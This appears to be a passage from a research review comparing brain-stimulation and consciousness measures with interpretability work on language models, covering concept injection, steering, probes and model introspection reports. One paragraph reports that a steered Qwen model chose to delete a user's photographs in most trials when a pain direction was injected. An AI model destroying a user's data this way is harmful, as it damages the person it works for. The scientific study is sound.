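The distinction between decodable and used information holds in both kinds of system. Ritchie and colleagues point out that engineers can control prosthetic limbs by decoding brain activity without knowing how the brain uses it. Stimulation experiments give more direct evidence. *Playing the electric light orchestra* (Cicmil and Krug, 2015) reviews one in which Uka and DeAngelis electrically stimulated neurons in MT, the motion area, while monkeys judged depth. Stimulation biased coarse judgments of how near or far a patch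 of dots was, but not fine judgments of its depth relative to its surroundings, although some MT neurons were sensitive enough to support them. Similarly, the last layer of the vision transformers contained an object count that had no effect on the answer.

In both brains and networks, researchers can compare correct with incorrect trials to test whether a representation is used, but the comparison is weaker evidence in a network. A person who sees the same faint shape twice may be right once and wrong once, so the experimenter can compare the two outcomes for the same stimulus. A network without randomness always gives the same answer to the same image, so its correct and incorrect trials are on different images, which may differ in difficulty. Researchers can make up for this by intervening on the network, as Dai and colleagues did when they copied activations from solved card puzzles into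 failed ones.

Confidence can also change independently of performance in both brains and artificial agents. *Human perceptual and metacognitive decision-making rely on distinct brain networks* cites experiments that changed people's confidence without changing how well they told stimuli apart, and removing the self-model of Phua's agent had the same effect. But the agent's wiring guaranteed this result, whereas nobody designed the brain's wiring, so a similar dissociation there is evidence of how the brain is organised.

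### What is easier in a network

Researchers can record every activation in a network, while electrodes sample a tiny fraction of a brain's neurons and a scanner averages over many of them. When an experimenter replays an input to a network and changes one component, any difference in the output must come from that change. To reach a similar conclusion, brain researchers have to run many trials with and without stimulation in random order, because attention, fatigue and noise also vary.

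Removing a component is also more predictable in a network. *Focal optogenetic suppression in macaque area MT biases direction discrimination* used light to silence part of MT in two monkeys during a task like Kiani and Shadlen's, with moving dots and a safe option. This changed the monkeys' choices and confidence, but only temporarily, perhaps because other neurons compensated. A network with fixed weights can't learn to compensate between trials, but its other components may still make up for the loss within a single pass, so a small effect is ambiguous there too.

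### Separate readers and a shared stream

If activity in the frontal cortex follows the strength of a signal in the visual cortex, information about that signal has probably travelled from one region to the other. In a transformer, finding a signal from an early layer in a late layer is weaker evidence that later layers have read it, because the signal may just have stayed in the residual stream.

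Different brain regions can also respond differently to the same intervention. In *Linking neural population formatting to function*, researchers stimulated either MT or part of the prefrontal cortex while monkeys reported the direction of moving dots. If the dots moved right and the stimulated neurons preferred upward motion, for example, stimulating MT tended to produce an answer in between, such as up and to the right. After prefrontal stimulation, monkeys sometimes reported the dots' visible direction and sometimes the neurons' preferred one. This suggests that the brain averaged the two directions before choosing an answer in the MT case, but chose between them in the prefrontal case.

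A vector added to the residual stream is available to every later component, so a layer's position can't show which components read the vector. Those components can be identified by their function, and a comparable experiment in a transformer has to target them directly. Macar and colleagues did this when they reset the gate features in Gemma and measured how detection changed.

This problem depends on the architecture. In *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, Wang and Reid (2026) studied Mamba models, which have a residual stream but also pass a compressed memory, called the recurrent state, from each token to the next. They adapted the Jacobian lens to look for intermediate concepts, which a model needs for its answer but doesn't write. In Mamba-2, the recurrent state revealed these concepts better than the residual stream did on all six kinds of task. Combining the two worked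 better than using the residual stream alone on at least five of the six kinds in every Mamba model tested. An experimenter could therefore compare the residual stream with the recurrent state in these models, but a separate memory of the text isn't necessarily a monitor.

### Less noise and less feedback

A brain benefits from monitoring its signals partly because they are noisy. When it responds to a faint grating, one can't tell from the grating alone whether that particular response was reliable. In a single pass through a standard transformer, by contrast, the input alone determines the strength of each internal signal.

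This makes a monitor less useful to a network, but not useless. A network may need much less computation to use the strength of a signal it has already computed than to predict that strength from the input. Researchers can also add noise. Wu and Xiao built corruption into the channel in their experiment, and agents responded to corruption of their own messages.

Brains and transformers also differ in feedback. Later visual areas in the brain send signals back to earlier ones, so a later state can affect the state it monitors. In a single pass, a transformer's later layers can't change its earlier ones at the same token position. But when a language model writes, its own words become input for later positions. Wang and Reid also point to looped models, which run the same layers several times before producing an output. The lack of recurrence is therefore a good objection to comparing a brain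 with one pass through a standard transformer, but it is weaker for a model that is writing an answer, and weaker still for looped models and Mamba.

### What shapes a report

Training affects reports in both animals and models. Monkeys learn through rewards which response to give, and people differ in how sure they need to be before they say they saw something. Among language models, preference training made Gemma answer "no" by default when asked about injected thoughts, while some small models are biased toward "yes". *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) attributes all of these small models' apparent detection to a general shift toward "yes", which also occurred on questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment.

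Removing a trained denial doesn't necessarily produce a report. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (Ferrara, 2026) tested Llama and Qwen models with a direction that separates descriptions of pain from descriptions of fear, sadness and other sensations. Ferrara injected the direction while the models did neutral tasks, then asked them what had changed. An injection can alter what a model writes, so in a control condition the model received only its altered text, without the injection.

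The models almost never named the injected pain, and when they did, the text alone could nearly always explain it. Yet a probe applied just before the report distinguished pain from sadness with 98% to 100% accuracy. The injected direction also affected behaviour. When Qwen2.5-32B had to choose between deleting a user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp, it deleted the photographs in 80% to 83% of trials with the pain direction and in 16% to 29% with the sadness direction. Removing the Qwen models' trained denial of feelings with an adapter (a small set of added weights) did not make them name the state.

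The pattern looks like blindsight, since the state guides behaviour without being reported. But the patient GY could see and report normally in the intact part of his visual field, so he had the general ability to report what he saw. There is no comparable evidence that these models have a pain state without an injection, or that they could report one. As the closest substitute, Ferrara trained another adapter to make the report. In the 7B and 8B models, it correctly named the injected state on all 40 held-out tasks. This shows that the information was available at the point of report, but not that the original models had a process for reporting it.

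Human text also influences what models report, because it contains many descriptions of inner states. Claude sometimes claimed an emotional reaction to an injected concept, and Lindsey warns that such details may be made up. Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Did I See It or Think It?*, found that changing a prompt's wording could produce false reports without any injection. Under one version of their prompt, Gemma-3-27B reported an injected thought for 93% of ordinary images of objects, naming associations such as "temptation" for an apple. People also learn from others how to talk about their experiences, but a monkey that looks at a target to report stimulation has no learned phrases to repeat.

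### A brain measure that reversed

Phua's negative result is the clearest case of a brain measure failing in an artificial network. The measure is the perturbational complexity index (PCI), which Adenauer Casali and colleagues introduced in 2013 to measure how complicated the brain's response is to a magnetic pulse. Researchers apply the pulse through the skull, record the response with electrodes on the scalp and calculate how much an algorithm can compress the recording. When people are awake, the response is varied and hard to compress. In deep sleep and under anaesthesia, it is simpler, more stereotyped and easier to compress.

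Phua's version, called PCI-A, injects a burst of noise into an agent's internal state and records the states that follow. It converts them to zeros and ones and compresses them with the Lempel–Ziv algorithm, which replaces repeated sequences with references to earlier ones. The harder the record is to compress, the higher the score. Agents with a global workspace scored lowest by a wide margin. If complexity measured integration, they would be expected to score highest, because a workspace makes many parts of an agent depend on shared information. The table gives averages and standard deviations over 20 trained agents of each kind.

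| Agent | PCI-A |
|---|---|
| Feedforward, with no memory | 0.84 ± 0.18 |
| Recurrent | 0.78 ± 0.02 |
| Recurrent with a global workspace | 0.33 ± 0.02 |

Phua suggests three explanations, which could all be true. The first is redundancy. If four units each produce eight binary values after the burst and a shared signal drives them all, each might produce 01101001, and the algorithm can store the sequence once and repeat it. If the units vary independently, it has to store nearly all 32 values. The second is that a bottleneck may pull the agent back toward a few familiar states, so that disturbances fade in a simple way. The third is that the burst may make the simpler agents behave in a disorganised way, which is hard to compress.

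The feedforward agent had the highest average score, which fits the third explanation. This agent carries no internal state from one step to the next, so the burst could influence later steps only by changing what the agent did in its environment.

Phua describes injecting the noise into the workspace and then recording the workspace, but the two simpler agents have no workspace. Phua must have used some other state in those agents. This weakens the comparison, because part of the gap may come from differences between the recorded states.

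Phua also tried subtracting the complexity of incorrect trials from that of correct ones, to discount the disorder that comes with failure. The corrected score still explained only 2% of the variation in how much agents' accuracy fell under unfamiliar conditions, beyond the roughly 15% explained by an index of how widely the workspace shares information.

A measure validated on brains can reverse in this way because it depends on features that brains share. A person's brain keeps much the same anatomy when they fall asleep, so a drop in complexity reflects a change in how its parts interact. Complexity can be low because the parts barely affect each other or because they all do the same thing. Building a workspace into an agent can make its parts depend more on each other but also make them more alike, which reduces complexity. Phua therefore treats the result as a limit on applying PCI to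 engineered agents. The result doesn't refute PCI in people or integrated information theory, the theory of consciousness that motivated the test.

### Microstimulation and concept injection

Concept injection resembles electrical microstimulation, in which an electrode passes a small current into the brain and makes nearby neurons fire. Cicmil and Krug describe a classic experiment by Salzman and colleagues, in which monkeys watched moving dots and reported their direction with an eye movement. Neurons in a small patch of the visual area MT tend to prefer the same direction of motion. The researchers found a patch's preferred direction, placed the dots in the part of the visual field that the patch responds to, and stimulated the patch with 10 microamperes on a random half of trials.

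Stimulation made the monkeys more likely to report the preferred direction, whether the motion was easy or hard to judge. At 80 microamperes the bias disappeared and the monkeys performed worse overall, probably because the current added noise and spread beyond the patch. Moving the electrode by about a tenth of a millimetre also removed the bias, so the effect depended on which neurons the current reached.

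Concept injection likewise adds a signal with a known meaning and compares its effect with that of other signals. The effect also depends on dose, which Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues define relative to the length of the activation vector *h*:

*h*′ = *h* + α‖*h*‖*v̂*.

Here *v̂* is the concept's direction, scaled to length 1, and α is the dose. If *h* is (3, 4), its length is 5, so a dose of 0.2 along (1, 0) gives (4, 4). At the best layer of Gemma-3-27B, the model usually missed injections with a dose of 0.1. With a dose of 0.2 and a plain grey image, it reported an injection in 44.7% of trials, but in 22.7% it named the injected concept as something visible in the image. The rate of this mistake about the source rose to 51% with a dose of 0.4.

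Salzman's monkeys had to report the motion, not the stimulation, so the experiment shows that the brain uses MT activity to judge the outside world. Its counterpart in a language model is ordinary steering, which provides little evidence about introspection.

*Perceptography unveils the causal contribution of inferior temporal cortex to visual perception* (Shahbazi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes a closer parallel to asking a model about an injection. The researchers trained two monkeys to report whether light had activated about a cubic millimetre of their inferior temporal cortex, a late visual area. When the researchers began to alter the picture on the screen briefly in every trial, both monkeys often mistook the alteration for stimulation, and their false-alarm rates rose from 8% and 5% to 39% and 38%. Within a day, they learned to tell the two apart, and the rates fell to 8% and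 6%.

The monkeys probably detected stimulation by how it changed what they saw. They may have learned which visual distortion earned a reward without representing anything about their own brains, so even detecting stimulation doesn't show that an animal monitors its own brain. Some language models seem less likely to confuse an injected concept with the concept's word in the input. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* asked models to find the position of an injected concept, and they did poorly when the word itself appeared at that position instead of an injection.

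A visible image also had opposite effects in the two experiments. The monkeys were worst at detecting stimulation when the screen was blank, which fits the idea that they relied on distortions of the picture. Gemma's detection rate fell from 44.7% with the grey image to 15.3% with an image of an unrelated object, at the same layer and dose. But the researchers injected the concept while Gemma was writing its answer, and injecting it at the image positions may be closer to stimulating visual cortex. One injection at those positions made Gemma describe pizzas in a photograph of a zebra. Such injections can lead a model to report seeing the concept while rarely reporting an injected thought.

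Neither method produces a fully natural state. An electrode excites whatever nerve fibres lie near it, in a pattern that ordinary vision may never produce. It also adds everything that those neurons encode. For example, patches of MT can prefer a depth as well as a direction of motion. *Perceptual “Read-Out” of Conjoined Direction and Disparity Maps in Extrastriate Area MT* examined how this changes the effect of stimulation at 102 sites in three monkeys.

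A concept vector is more natural in one respect, since researchers derive it from the model's own responses to text. But the dose can be large. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues used a dose of 1.3 for one Qwen model, so the added vector was longer than the original activation. If the two were at right angles, the injection would turn the activation by 52 degrees, compared with 11 degrees at a dose of 0.2.

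Electrical current in brain stimulation and vector length in a model are both poor measures of how much an intervention disturbs later processing. Ferrara addressed this by rescaling random directions until they changed the model's next-word probabilities as much as the pain direction did, to within 3%. A match this close would be very hard to achieve in a brain.

Animals and models also learn the task differently. According to Cicmil and Krug, monkeys need thousands of rewarded trials to detect weak currents reliably, after which they can detect about 6 microamperes in the primary visual cortex and 11 in the inferior temporal cortex. They need little training to detect strong stimulation of the primary visual cortex. In *Optogenetic stimulation of the primary visual cortex drives activity*, a monkey that had learned to report only visual targets reached 86% on its first day with stimulation.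 Most concept-injection experiments give a model instructions but no feedback, so its failures are more like those of an untrained animal.

Training can also change the system being tested. Monkeys that learned to detect weak stimulation at one site in the primary visual cortex became worse at detecting visual stimuli in the corresponding part of the visual field. Retraining on the visual task reversed the effect. Like the success of Ferrara's trained adapter, this shows that learning can make a signal available for report that wasn't available before.

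### How much depends on the analogy

The argument for the comparison is that the logic of an intervention doesn't depend on what a system is made of, so the same tests of causal use apply to brains and networks. Some evidence also suggests that artificial networks respond to disturbances as the visual cortex does. In *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior*, Mehrer, Lonnqvist and colleagues (2025) used networks whose units form a map like that of the cortex to predict how stimulation would affect monkeys' behaviour. The predictions for individual sites correlated strongly with what the monkeys did, which would be surprising if such networks resembled the visual cortex only superficially.

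The case against the comparison is that brain experiments rely on background knowledge that researchers don't have about language models. In brains, they know a good deal about which regions are connected, they can compare a patient's reports with those of healthy people, and they know that PCI falls under anaesthesia. Phua's result shows that a measure can lose its meaning without this background. Reports may be even less reliable, because a model has learned from human text what a report of an inner state should sound like. The success of Mehrer and colleagues does little to answer this objection, since they designed their networks to resemble the visual cortex and predicted responses to images, not reports about internal states.

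The analogy seems much better for designing experiments than for interpreting them. Someone who rejects it can still accept that resetting Gemma's gates reduces its detection of injected concepts, because this causal result doesn't depend on evidence from brains. Both sides can also accept that a state can be present and affect behaviour without being reported. Ferrara's probes and button choices support this conclusion in models, and GY's pointing and betting support it in people, though sceptics about blindsight would dispute the human case.

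Claims that a marker means the same thing in brains and neural networks depend on the analogy between them. Even if frontal activity that follows a visual signal is evidence of monitoring in people, a late layer that follows an early one isn't evidence of monitoring in a transformer without further tests. One way to justify using a brain marker on a network is to try it on artificial agents known to have or lack the relevant mechanism, as Phua did with the workspace.
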